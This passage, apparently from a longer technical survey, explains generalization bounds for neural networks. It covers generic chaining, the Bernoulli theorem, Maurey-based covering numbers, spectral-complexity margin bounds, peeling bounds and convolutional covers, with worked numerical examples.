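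That lemma does not cover Gaussian mixture models, where each loss depends on several linear functions, or networks with several output scores. For the mixture model, earlier work used λ of order √(log³n · log(max(p, n))/n). Van de Geer reduces this to order √(log p/n) by showing that the distances between losses are no larger than those of a suitable Gaussian process on the ℓ1 ball, then applying the comparison principle. For p ≥ n, the new λ is smaller by a factor of (log n)^(3/2), about 36 at n = 50,000.

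### At most a factor of log n

How much can generic chaining save in general? Sudakov's lower bound, which Guédon and Prochno state alongside Dudley's integral, limits the answer. For a Gaussian process with expected supremum W and any scale u,

W ≥ c·u·√log N(u),

with an absolute constant c. In a graph of √log N(u) against u, Dudley's bound is the area under the curve, and Sudakov's is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it.

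Take the Gaussian process whose distance is the empirical L2 distance on the class. Sudakov's inequality gives √log N(u) ≤ W/(cu). Start the chain at the diameter D, which changes only constants, and stop it at a = W/√n. Then

∫ₐᴰ √log N(u) du ≤ (W/c) log(D√n/W).

Zadik includes a short proof that W ≥ D/√(2π), obtained by looking only at two points at distance D. The logarithm is therefore at most ½ log n + 0.92. After adding the cut-off term 4a, the entropy bound on R̂ is at most

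(W/√n)·[4 + (12/c)(½ log n + 0.92)].

The generic chaining bound is 2.9γ₂/√n, which is at least W/√n. Switching from the entropy integral to generic chaining on the same class with the same distance therefore saves at most a factor of order log n. Ignoring constants, this limit is 6.3 at n = 50,000 and 11 at n = 1 billion. It is smaller for ellipsoids, because the sum of L numbers is at most √L times the square root of the sum of their squares. An ellipsoid with 50,000 axes has only 16 levels, so the limit is √16 = 4, again ignoring constants.

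This limit applies to the true covering numbers. If an estimate of log N(u) is a thousand times too large, the entropy bound can exceed W/√n by much more than a logarithmic factor. A better cover would remove that excess without generic chaining.

### Random signs and the Bernoulli theorem

Talagrand's lower bound applies to Gaussian processes, and the signed process in a generalization bound can have a much smaller supremum than the Gaussian process with the same distances. Consider n functions, where function i equals 1 on training example i and 0 on the others. The largest signed average is 1/n unless every sign is −1. If Gaussians replace the signs, the largest average is about 4.2/n for n = 50,000, and γ₂ is at least of that order.

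Pathak and Zhivotovskiy extend the lower bound γ₂ ≤ C·E sup_t ⟨X, t⟩ from Gaussian vectors to many other random vectors X. They require the Kullback–Leibler divergence between X and a shifted copy of X to be at most a constant times the squared length of the shift. Vectors with independent double-exponential coordinates satisfy this condition, but vectors of random signs do not, because a small shift moves all the mass to values that the signs never take, which makes the divergence infinite.

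A version of Sudakov's bound for random signs shows where the difference comes from. Bednorz, Martynek and Meller (2026), in *A short proof of the Bernoulli decomposition theorem*, recall that m functions with values in [0, 1] and pairwise empirical L2 distances of at least a satisfy, in the notation used here,

E max X_f ≥ c·min{a√(log m), a²√n}.

This agrees with the Gaussian bound when log m ≤ na². For the n functions above, na² is 2 and log m is 10.8, so the weaker term applies.

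The Gaussian supremum is, however, at most √(2 log(2n)) times the supremum with random signs, a factor of 4.8 at n = 50,000. Each Gaussian variable gᵢ is a fair sign times an independent magnitude |gᵢ|. With the magnitudes fixed, the contraction lemma shows that replacing each of them with the largest one cannot decrease the expected supremum, and the expected value of the largest is at most this factor. Together with the upper bound above, this implies that the entropy integral exceeds the true Rademacher complexity by at most a factor of order (log n)^(3/2).

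Two simple bounds are available for signs. One is chaining, which gives R̂ ≤ 2.9γ₂/√n. The other is the L1 size of f, which no signed average can exceed. Talagrand conjectured that an optimal combination of the two is always sharp, and Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved it in work published in 2014. By this result, the Bernoulli theorem, one can write every function in the class as f = f₁ + f₂ such that

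(1/n) Σᵢ |f₁(zᵢ)| ≤ C·R̂ for every f, and γ₂(F₂) ≤ C·√n·R̂,

where F₂ is the set of all the parts f₂ and C is an absolute constant. For the n functions above, f₂ is zero. Dudley's chain with a cut-off is already a decomposition of this kind. The remainder f − π_m(f) plays the part of f₁, and the links add up to f₂. The theorem guarantees that the best decomposition loses only a constant factor, but for a given class of networks one still has to find it.

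The 2014 proof is technically involved, and three new proofs date from 2026. *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (Liu and Zadik, 2026) adapts the estimation argument by replacing Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise, whose tails are too heavy for a finite mean, and squared error with a capped version in which each coordinate contributes min{1, |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|²/t²} at noise level t. This gives a rate-distortion integral for random signs, and the expected supremum is at least 1/(80π), or about 1/251, times the integral's largest value over all distributions μ. The argument also describes the largest expected value of the process at a random index with a prescribed distribution, a result previously available only for Gaussian processes. Liu and Zadik used ChatGPT Pro to first sketch the inequality relating information to error under Cauchy noise.

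An internal model at OpenAI produced an independent proof, which Liu describes as short. One of its main ingredients is a comparison that grew out of Liu's work. There is an absolute constant C such that E φ(X) ≤ E φ(C·G) for any suitably scaled sub-Gaussian vector X and any convex function φ, where G is a standard Gaussian vector. Choosing φ(x) = sup_t ⟨x, t⟩ recovers the comparison of suprema. Bednorz and colleagues stay closer to the 2014 proof and simplify its central construction of partitions. They limit each coordinate to a window around a centre, split it into two increasing functions whenever the centre moves, and show that each refinement of the scale lowers the expected supremum by enough to bound the corresponding terms of the chain.

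## Covering a network's weights and integrating the result

Chaining needs an estimate of log N(ε) at every scale. For neural networks, one standard way to get it is to count the weights, and another is to limit their size. Take a network with L layers,

f(x) = σ_L(A_L σ_{L−1}(A_{L−1} ⋯ σ₁(A₁x))),

where Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, with spectral norm at most sᵢ. The fixed nonlinearity σᵢ maps zero to zero and is ρᵢ-Lipschitz. For the common ReLU function, max{0, x}, ρᵢ is 1. Let Π be the product of all the ρᵢsᵢ. The network can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most Π. Write B for the root mean square length of the n training inputs. The distance between two networks is the root mean square length of the difference between their score vectors on the sample.

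### Counting weights

Suppose we replace Aᵢ with another matrix Aᵢ′ that obeys the same limit, and leave the other layers alone. The earlier layers stretch the inputs by at most the product of their ρⱼsⱼ, the difference Aᵢ − Aᵢ′ stretches the result by at most its own spectral norm, and the later layers again stretch by at most their ρⱼsⱼ. The scores therefore move by at most

B · Π · ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ′‖ / sᵢ,

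an estimate that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, also use. If every layer changes by at most a fraction t = ε/(LBΠ) of its limit sᵢ, then changing the layers one at a time moves the scores by at most ε in total. The volume argument that covers a Euclidean ball works for any norm, so the matrices with p entries and spectral norm at most sᵢ have a net of at most (3/t)^p members at scale t·sᵢ. Multiplying the sizes of the L nets gives, for P weights in total,

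log N(ε) ≤ P log(3LBΠ/ε).

The entropy depends on the Lipschitz constant Π only through log Π, which is a sum of L terms. If every spectral norm is 2, log Π is about 0.69L, so the entropy is of order P·(L + log(1/ε)). For small ε this is at most of order P·L·log(1/ε).

Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, limit the individual weights to the range from −c to c instead. Their net consists of the networks whose weights have b binary places. A unit adds up at most W inputs and a bias, so each layer multiplies the largest value by at most (W + 1)c, and rounding errors of 2⁻ᵇ grow to at most L(W + 1)^L c^(L−1) 2⁻ᵇ at the output. For five layers of width 1,000 with c = 1, an output error of 0.1 requires 56 binary places per weight. The resulting entropy is at most

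30 · W²L · log₂((W + 1)^L c^L / ε),

and W²L is the number of weights up to a constant. Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound of the same form when W and L are at least 60 and ε is below 1/2, so the factor L is real. Their distance, however, covers the whole input cube, so the lower bound does not carry over to the distance on the sample, where the entropy of the losses never exceeds n log(3/ε).

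Parameter counting works well when the network is small compared with the sample. It gives the right rates in nonparametric regression, where the theorist chooses how fast the network grows with the sample size n. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) puts a uniform grid on each weight and gets a covering number whose exponent is the number of nonzero weights. Ou and Bölcskei's sharper analysis removes a factor of log⁶ n from the best earlier rate for estimating Lipschitz functions with deep networks.

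For binary classifiers, the VC dimension can replace the metric entropy, and it requires no bound on the weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with P weights and L layers has VC dimension at most of order P·L·log P, and that some networks reach order P·L·log(P/L). The lower bound uses a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. Each weight aⱼ has the expansion 0.b₁b₂…b_m, and on input (j, i) the network selects aⱼ and extracts its ith digit, so choosing the digits freely produces every labelling of the pairs (j, i). Extracting several digits at a time gives the logarithmic factor, and depth increases the VC dimension because more layers can read more digits.

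The explicit upper bound on the VC dimension replaces L with an average depth that counts weights near the input more heavily. For five equal layers the average is 3. With five million weights the VC dimension is at most about 300 million, so √(VC dimension/n) at n = 50,000 is about 80. The spectral-norm cover also gives a vacuous bound. The ramp loss is 2/γ-Lipschitz in the scores, so with Π = 32, B = 1 and margin γ = 1, 3LBΠ/ε becomes 960/ε and the entropy integral gives R̂ ≤ 336. Any estimate proportional to P is vacuous when a network has 100 weights per example.

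### Maurey's lemma

To stay useful when P > n, a bound has to limit something other than the number of weights. "Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" (Bartlett et al., 2017) limits the norms of the weight matrices, and its proof became a model for later work. The proof starts from a lemma of Bernard Maurey on approximating a weighted average using only a few of its terms.

Let U = Σ αᵢVᵢ, where the Vᵢ are vectors of length at most 1 and the weights αᵢ are nonnegative with sum β. By Maurey's lemma, for every k there are k of the vectors, with repetitions allowed, whose average, multiplied by β, lies within β/√k of U.

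The proof is by sampling. Draw an index I that equals i with probability αᵢ/β. The random vector βV_I has mean Σ (αᵢ/β)·βVᵢ = U. Now draw k independent copies and average them. The expected squared distance of the average from U is

(1/k)·(E|βV_I|² − |U|²) ≤ β²/k,

since the cross terms between independent draws vanish. At least one outcome of the sampling does no worse than the expected value, and that outcome is the required average.

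The error does not depend on the number of vectors being mixed. If U is a weighted average of a million unit vectors, then the average of 100 suitable draws from them is within 0.1 of U. There are at most (10⁶)^100 ways to make the draws, so the entropy at scale 0.1 is at most 100 log 10⁶, or about 1,400. At the same scale, the volume bound for a ball in a million dimensions is 3.4 million.

### Covering one layer

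Consider a layer with d inputs and m units. Collect its inputs on the sample in a matrix H with one row per example, and let hⱼ be the column for input feature j. If a_{uj} is the weight from feature j to unit u, the outputs of unit u over the sample are Σⱼ a_{uj}hⱼ. Let E_{uj} be the n × m matrix whose column u is hⱼ divided by its length and whose other columns are zero. The matrix of all the layer's outputs is then

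Σ a_{uj} |hⱼ| E_{uj}, summed over all u and j.

Each E_{uj} has length 1 (the length of a matrix being the root of the sum of its squared entries), so the outputs are a mixture of the 2dm matrices ±E_{uj}. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total weight is at most

Σ_u Σⱼ |a_{uj}| |hⱼ| ≤ Σ_u |a_u| · |H| = b · |H|.

Here |a_u| is the length of the vector of weights coming into unit u, and b is the sum of these lengths over the units. Bartlett and colleagues write b as the (2,1) norm of the transposed weight matrix, ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁. Yang (2019) notes, in a rederivation of the proof in *ECE543 Project Paper*, that if the total weight falls short of b|H|, one can make up the difference by adding equal weight to some matrix and its negative, since the two cancel.

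Let B_H = |H|/√n be the root mean square length of the layer's inputs. Maurey's lemma with k = b²B_H²/ε², rounded up, puts some average within ε of the outputs in root mean square. There are at most (2dm)^k averages, so

log N(ε) ≤ ⌈b²B_H²/ε²⌉ · log(2dm).

This is the matrix covering lemma. The layer's dimensions appear only inside the logarithm, and this requires the (2,1) norm. Bartlett and colleagues also state the lemma for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), where the entropy gains a factor of m, the layer's width.

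*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) gets both kinds of cover from this construction. An average depends only on how many times each of the 2dm matrices occurs among the k draws. There are at most (2dm)^k such tallies, and also at most (1 + k)^(2dm), because each count lies between 0 and k. The first bound gives the norm-based entropy, which grows like 1/ε². The second gives 2dm·log(1 + k), which scales with the parameter count and depends on the norms only through the logarithm.

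### Carrying the cover through the layers

The lemma covers the outputs of one layer for fixed inputs, but in a network the inputs to layer i depend on the weights below it. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build the net layer by layer. Let Xᵢ be the true outputs after layer i, with X₀ the data, and suppose X̂ᵢ₋₁ is an approximation to Xᵢ₋₁ from the net built so far. Apply the lemma with X̂ᵢ₋₁ as the fixed inputs to get a net at scale εᵢ for all the matrices AᵢX̂ᵢ₋₁. (With rows as examples this should read X̂ᵢ₋₁Aᵢᵀ, but the order of the factors doesn't matter here.) Choose the member Z of this net nearest to AᵢX̂ᵢ₋₁ and set X̂ᵢ = σᵢ(Z). Then

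|Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ| ≤ ρᵢ|AᵢXᵢ₋₁ − AᵢX̂ᵢ₋₁| + ρᵢ|AᵢX̂ᵢ₋₁ − Z| ≤ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ · |Xᵢ₋₁ − X̂ᵢ₋₁| + ρᵢεᵢ,

where distances are root mean square over the sample. A layer multiplies the error it inherits by at most ρᵢsᵢ and adds ρᵢεᵢ of its own. Unrolling the recursion gives a final error of at most

Σᵢ ρᵢεᵢ · ∏_{j>i} ρⱼsⱼ.

Each choice of net element in layer i − 1 needs its own net in layer i, so the sizes of the nets multiply and their entropies add. The entropy of layer i depends on the length of X̂ᵢ₋₁, which should be at most B∏_{j<i} ρⱼsⱼ. Bartlett and colleagues ensure this by requiring the nets' members to belong to the class, and so to obey the spectral-norm limits. Maurey's averages need not belong to the class, although Yang asserts that they do. An average that puts all its weight on one feature j corresponds to a matrix whose (2,1) norm is b|H|/|hⱼ|, which exceeds b whenever another feature is nonzero.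 Rescaling restores the length bound without enlarging the nets. Every true output AᵢX̂ᵢ₋₁ is at most sᵢ times as long as X̂ᵢ₋₁, so we can shrink any longer net matrix to exactly that length. This projects it onto a ball that contains all the true outputs, and the projection cannot increase its distance from any of them.

The total entropy is then, apart from rounding k up,

log N ≤ log(2W²) · Σᵢ bᵢ² B² ∏_{j<i} ρⱼ²sⱼ² / εᵢ²,

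where bᵢ limits the (2,1) norm in layer i and W is the largest width, including the input dimension. Rounding up at most doubles a layer's entropy, because if the unrounded k is below 1, the zero matrix is a net by itself. Bartlett and colleagues leave the rounding out. Graf and colleagues keep it, and a harmonic number replaces the logarithm of n in their final bound.

### Dividing the error among the layers

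The scales εᵢ are free as long as the final error is at most ε. Give layer i a share αᵢ of it, with the shares adding up to 1:

εᵢ = αᵢε / (ρᵢ ∏_{j>i} ρⱼsⱼ).

Substituting this into the entropy, the factors from the layers below i combine with those from the layers above it, and only sᵢ is missing from the product:

log N(ε) ≤ (B²Π² log(2W²)/ε²) · Σᵢ rᵢ²/αᵢ², with rᵢ = bᵢ/sᵢ.

A larger share for one layer makes its net smaller but leaves less for the others. Setting the derivative of rᵢ²/αᵢ² equal across layers gives rᵢ²/αᵢ³ = constant, so the best αᵢ is proportional to rᵢ^(2/3). Let S = Σᵢ rᵢ^(2/3). With αᵢ = rᵢ^(2/3)/S, the sum becomes S²·Σᵢ rᵢ^(2/3) = S³. The network's entropy is therefore

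log N(ε) ≤ B² log(2W²) · R_A²/ε², where R_A = Π · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

R_A is the spectral complexity. Giving each layer an equal share of the error would replace S³ with L²Σᵢ rᵢ². If four layers have ratio 1 and a fifth has ratio 100, the last factor in R_A is 129 with the best shares and 500 with equal ones. When all the ratios are the same, equal shares are best.

The proof also works if bᵢ measures the weights from reference matrices Mᵢ instead of from zero, provided we fix the Mᵢ before seeing the data. Then bᵢ limits the (2,1) norm of (Aᵢ − Mᵢ)ᵀ, and we shift each net by the contribution of Mᵢ, which doesn't change the net's size. For residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity as reference. Graf and colleagues use the initial weights. The spectral norms in Π are still those of the full matrices Aᵢ.

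### The entropy integral and the margin bound

Since an ε-net for the scores gives a 2ε/γ-net for the ramp losses, the losses have entropy at most C²/ε², with

C = (2B/γ) · R_A · √log(2W²).

Entropy of this form needs a cut-off a, and the entropy integral gives

R̂ ≤ 4a + (12C/√n) · log(1/a).

Bartlett and colleagues take a = n^(−3/2), which makes the logarithm 1.5 log n. After rounding √log(2W²) up to log(2W), they obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ for every network in the class,

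Pr[error] ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 8/n + 72 · log(2W) · log n · B·R_A/(γ√n) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With δ corrected as before, Yang's choice a = 1/n gives 48·√log(2W²) instead of 72·log(2W). A union bound over margins and norms then replaces the preset limits with the trained network's own norms, which doubles the 72 and adds 1/L to each norm. The published argument for this step is incorrect for margins above n/2, and Yang repairs it by extending the grid to all powers of 2. No practical network has margins that large, so the repair does not change any numbers of interest.

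The main term is of order B·R_A·log W/(γ√n). The number of weights appears in it only through a logarithm, and the number of classes appears only as one of the widths.

### A five-layer network

Take five layers of width 1,000, ReLU activations, spectral norms of 2, a ratio bᵢ/sᵢ of 10 in every layer, inputs of length 1, margin 1 and n = 50,000. Then

Π = 2⁵ = 32,
(5 · 10^(2/3))^(3/2) = 5^(3/2) · 10 = 111.8,
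R_A = 32 · 111.8 = 3,578.

Dividing by √n = 223.6 gives B·R_A/(γ√n) = 16.0, and multiplying by log 1,000 = 6.9 gives 110, so the bound is vacuous even without its constants. With them, the main term is about 95,000 in the form Bartlett and colleagues print, and about 32,000 with Yang's choices.

Choosing a more carefully does not make the bound useful. Stopping the chain where the entropy reaches n/9 gives a = 3C/√n. Here C is 27,000, so a is 366, while two losses can differ by at most 1. At scale 1 the estimated entropy is 740 million, about 130,000 times too large for the chain to begin. When every training margin is at least 1, the integral needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples to guarantee a test error of 10%. For the same network, the parameter-counting cover with a single well-chosen net needs about 6 × 10¹⁰.

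The assumed ratio of 10 is also generous. A random Gaussian matrix of width 1,000 has a ratio of about 500, and an orthogonal matrix has exactly 1,000. A ratio of 500 in every layer would turn the 16 into 800. A ratio of 10 fits a layer whose weights are close to a low-rank matrix or to their reference values.

The two bounds of Graf and colleagues are closer to each other, though still far above 1. For this network, their norm-based bound on R̂ is about 33,000 and their parameter-counting bound about 760. Lowering every spectral norm to 1, with the ratio unchanged, reduces them to about 1,100 and 620. The parameter-counting bound changes little because the norms appear inside a logarithm. Graf and colleagues observed the same in a ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Their norm-based bound was 10¹⁰ and their parameter-counting bound 880. When they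 constrained the norms during training, the norm-based bound dropped to 1.8 × 10⁸ and the parameter-counting bound only to 780, while test error fell slightly, from 24% to 21%. They argue that the norm-based measure is more informative despite its larger value, because it follows the observed generalization gaps more closely.

### Where depth enters

In the five-layer example, the main term is 32 · 10 · 11.2/223.6. The factor 32 is the product of the spectral norms, 10 is the ratio, and 11.2 = 5^(3/2) comes from dividing the error among the layers. Removing any one of them still leaves the term above 1 once log W is included. Without the product it would be 3.5, without the ratio 11, and without the depth factor 9.9. But only the product grows exponentially with depth, as the values of B·R_A/(γ√n) for other depths show, with the ratio still at 10 and log W left out:

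| Layers | All spectral norms 1 | All spectral norms 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.2 million |

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network does not move it from the right column to the left, because the margins shrink by the same factor as Π. The relevant quantity is BΠ/γ, the ratio of the longest score vector the norms allow to the margin the network achieves. The bound covers the worst case, in which an input lines up with the most-stretched direction of every layer in turn. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, trace the exponential factor to the use of the output margin alone and avoid it with a margin that measures perturbations at all layers at once. In 2026, Li and Xu still list the exponential growth of norm products and the growth of VC bounds with model size among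 the main defects of existing bounds.

The left column grows like L^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues call this dependence unavoidable because the (2,1) norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, which makes every ratio at least 1. So even with Π = 1, the bound becomes trivial at a depth of about n^(1/3), or 37 layers for 50,000 examples. Yang disagrees and moves the product of spectral norms inside the sum, which removes the ratios from the formula. This rewriting is correct, but the dependence remains because each term of the new sum is still at least Π^(2/3) for ReLU networks. The exception is a nonzero reference matrix Mᵢ, because a layer that stays close to Mᵢ can have a ratio far below 1, and a layer that equals Mᵢ adds nothing to the sum.

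Other proofs use different norms and can give very different numbers. One approach, called peeling, removes one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity itself and uses no covers. Golowich and colleagues use it to prove that ReLU networks with real outputs and Frobenius norms at most Fᵢ satisfy

R̂(outputs) ≤ B · (√(2L log 2) + 1) · ∏ Fᵢ / √n.

The limits in the five-layer example allow Frobenius norms between 2 and 6.3. This bound is 0.52 if all of them are 2, in which case every layer has rank one, and 164 if all are 6.3. Yang compares the matrix cover with a peeling bound that limits the sum of absolute weights into each unit. The peeling bound is smaller by a factor of √W per layer, or 32 at width 1,000, if each layer has a single nonzero column of equal entries, while the matrix cover's bound is smaller by the same factor if the equal entries fill a single row instead. Graf and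 colleagues report that in trained networks the product of spectral norms is typically smaller than the corresponding product in the peeling bound.

### The lower bound and the gap

Part of the bound cannot be removed. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the ReLU networks with one output and Π ≤ r have

R̂(outputs) ≥ c · r · B/√n

for an absolute constant c. (Their theorem as printed omits a factor of 1/n that their definition of Rademacher complexity includes.) The proof hides linear functions inside deep networks. Given a vector a, let the first layer compute a·x and −a·x. ReLU keeps the positive part of each, the middle layers pass the two numbers on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. Since max{z, 0} − max{−z, 0} = z, the network computes a·x. The first layer has spectral norm √2·|a|, the last √2, and those in between 1, so Π = 2|a|. The class therefore contains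 every linear function with |a| ≤ r/2, and the supremum over these of the signed average is

(r/2) · (1/n) · |Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ|,

whose expected value is at least (r/2)·B/√(2n) by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality.

For the five-layer example, the lower bound is 0.051. The construction uses ratios bᵢ/sᵢ of at most 2, so it satisfies the example's limits. The proven range for the complexity of the outputs is therefore from 0.05, which is small enough for a useful guarantee, to the thousands that the cover gives. The lower bound contains Π but no logarithm, and it lacks the factor of 112 from the ratios and the depth. A better proof might remove that factor and the logarithms from the upper bound, but it could not remove Π if the bound must hold for every network that satisfies these norm limits.

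Golowich and colleagues strengthen the lower bound when only the spectral norms are limited. For a worst-case choice of data and loss, the complexity is at least of order Π·B·√W/(γ√n), where the extra factor √W is about 32 at width 1,000. Their construction needs an activation that acts on a whole vector at once, so it does not cover ReLU networks with more than one layer. Still, it shows why a general proof of this kind that assumes only Lipschitz activations needs a second norm, since spectral norms alone do not limit how many directions a layer uses. For Frobenius norms, they prove a lower bound of order B∏Fᵢ/(γ√n), which is within a factor of about √L of the peeling bound. Neither paper gives a comparably tight pair of bounds for the (2,1) norms used in the covering argument.

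## Tightening the cover with rank, sparsity and architecture

The spectral cover treats every layer as a dense matrix with limited norms, but trained networks often have more structure. Convolutional filters repeat across an image, many weight matrices are close to low rank, and sometimes only a few units respond to any one input. A class restricted to such networks has a smaller cover. Peeling can also turn norm limits into a bound without a cover, so a refined cover has to be compared with that method too.

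### Peeling

Peeling removes layers from the supremum one at a time, beginning at the output. Take a ReLU network with one real output and Frobenius norms at most F₁, …, F_L. Write h(x) for the vector that enters the last layer. The last layer is a single row of length at most F_L, so by Cauchy–Schwarz

sup Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ F_L · sup |Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)|.

Layer L−1 computes h(x) = max{0, A·g(x)}, where g(x) is the output of the layer below it. The squared length of Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) is a sum over the rows of A. Each row contributes its squared length times a number that depends only on its direction. Since the Frobenius norm limits the total squared length of the rows, the sum is largest when a single row has all of it. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, and Cauchy–Schwarz replaces the row with the bound F_{L−1} on its length. This gives F_{L−1}·|Σᵢ σᵢg(xᵢ)|, which contains the same expression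 one layer down.

Each step costs a factor of 2, because the contraction lemma applies to signed sums and a length has no sign. Earlier peeling bounds therefore contained 2^L. Golowich and colleagues keep these factors inside a logarithm. Let M be the product of the Fᵢ. By Jensen's inequality, nR̂ is at most (1/λ) log E sup exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)) for any λ > 0, and peeling inside the exponential gives

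nR̂ ≤ (1/λ)·[L log 2 + log E exp(λM·|Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ|)].

The length |Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ| has mean at most B√n, and flipping the sign σᵢ changes it by at most 2|xᵢ|, so the second logarithm is at most λMB√n + λ²M²B²n/2. Choosing λ = √(2L log 2)/(MB√n) gives the peeling bound already evaluated for the five-layer network, B·M·(√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n. This reduces the depth factor for 20 layers from about a million to 6.3.

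Compared with the spectral cover, peeling replaces L^(3/2) with √L, has no logarithm of n or of the width, and avoids the constant 12 from the entropy integral. But its proof needs an activation that acts on each coordinate separately and satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c ≥ 0, while the cover allows any fixed Lipschitz map. A larger drawback is that the peeling bound multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, whose product can be much larger than that of the spectral norms. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives the example of layers of rank r whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. Their spectral norms multiply to 1, but each Frobenius norm is √r, so the peeling bound requires on the order of r^L examples. For rank 10 and five layers, that is 100,000 before constants.

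Even the factor √L can go, at a price. Suppose the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ and M/Γ is moderate. Then in a deep network some early layer has nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, which makes it close to a matrix of rank one. Such a layer passes a single number upwards, and everything above it is a Lipschitz function of one variable, however many layers compute it. Golowich and colleagues obtain, up to logarithms, a bound of order

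B·M·√(log(M/Γ)/√n).

This bound falls only like n^(−1/4), so at n = 50,000 it is smaller than the √L version only for networks deeper than about 224·log(M/Γ) layers. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) gives a bound that is never worse than the √L version and does not depend on depth unless the spectral and Frobenius limits nearly coincide in nearly all the initial layers. The improvement is modest in practice, because when the Frobenius limit is well above the spectral limit in many layers, M is exponentially larger than the product of the spectral norms.

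### Distance from initialization

Gradient methods often leave the weights near their initial values, so a bound on their distance from initialization can be much smaller than a bound on their norm. The spectral cover can use this distance if its reference matrices are set to the initial weights, but it measures the distance in the (2,1) norm, which sums the distances moved by the individual units.

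Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use a path norm instead. For a network with one hidden layer, let wⱼ be the weights into unit j, wⱼ⁰ their initial values, and vₖⱼ the weight from unit j to the score of class k. The path norm is

κ = Σⱼ Σₖ |vₖⱼ|·|wⱼ − wⱼ⁰|,

so a unit that moves far but has little influence on the output adds little. Suppose there are W units with output weights ±1/√W, and all of them move the same distance. Then the (2,1) norm is √W times the path norm, a factor of 100 at width 10,000.

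The class limits the Frobenius norm of the output weights to R_V and the Frobenius distance of the hidden weights from initialization. For c classes, the bound on the Rademacher complexity, with a separate random sign for each pair of example and class, is

[√c·R_V·H₀ + G·κ·((2 + √5)·B + c_W·√λ)]/√n.

Here κ is the largest path norm in the class, G is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, and H₀ is the root mean square length of the hidden layer's output at initialization. The largest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is λ, and it is at most B². The width enters explicitly only through c_W, which grows like √log W. With ten classes, c_W is about 9.2 at width 100 and 11.1 at width 10,000. The first term remains even if the hidden weights stay at their initial values, because the output weights can still combine the initial features in any way that R_V allows.

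The proof uses a new form of peeling instead of an entropy integral. It places the class inside a finite union of simpler classes, which introduces the logarithm in c_W. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, and they report values below 1 for heavily overparameterized networks. The result covers any Lipschitz activation but only one hidden layer.

### Variation spaces: from peeling back to entropy

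Peeling can also supply a covering number. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) defines classes of functions recursively. The first class contains affine functions with bounded weights. The class at depth L contains all linear combinations of activated functions from depth L − 1 in which the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 1, together with the infinite-width limits of these combinations. For ReLU, this includes every network of any width in which the absolute weights into each unit after the first layer sum to at most 1.

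A peeling argument bounds the Rademacher complexity of the ReLU class for inputs of dimension d by

2C·√((L log 2 + log(d + 1))/n),

where C depends on the first-layer limits and the input domain. From this, Nakhleh and Nowak derive a metric entropy in L2 of order (L + log d)/ε². The conversion is possible because a class with many well-separated functions must have a large Rademacher complexity, which is also the idea behind Sudakov's inequality. Feeding this entropy back into the entropy integral would add a factor of log n, so for generalization the direct bound is better. The entropy is useful for other problems, such as estimating a function from noisy values.

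With C = 1, five layers, inputs of dimension 3,072 and n = 50,000, the bound is only 0.03. However, a network outside the class must first be scaled down by its path norm, the sum over all input-to-output paths of the product of the absolute weights along each path. If a unit has 1,000 equal incoming weights with Euclidean norm 1, their absolute values sum to about 32, and four layers of such units can multiply the path norm by a million.

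The ε² dependence cannot improve much in high dimension. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the entropy is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), which is ε^(−1.998) for d = 3,072. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove that extra ReLU layers enlarge the class by at most a constant factor, independent of depth. Deep networks can represent rapidly oscillating functions with few units, and this result implies that they do so through weights that rescale the signal at each layer, which the norm excludes.

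### Convolutions and residual connections

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters to every patch of an image. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, it contains a copy of each filter for every patch, and the (2,1) norm counts all the copies. For a 32 × 32 input and 3 × 3 filters, this norm is at least 341 times the filters' own (2,1) norm. Since the entropy bound grows with the square of the norm, the ordinary matrix cover makes it more than 100,000 times too large.

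Graf and colleagues apply Maurey's lemma to the filters. Their building blocks are convolutions with a single nonzero weight, which copy one input channel, shifted by a few pixels, into one output channel. The copy is no longer than the channel it came from, so the argument for dense layers carries over. The norm b is now the sum over output channels and filter positions of the length of the weights across input channels. For a layer with P weights, this gives

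log N(ε) ≤ ⌈b²B²/ε²⌉ · log(2P),

and the alternative count gives 2P·log(1 + ⌈b²B²/ε²⌉). Neither expression contains the size of the image, except through the length B of the layer's input.

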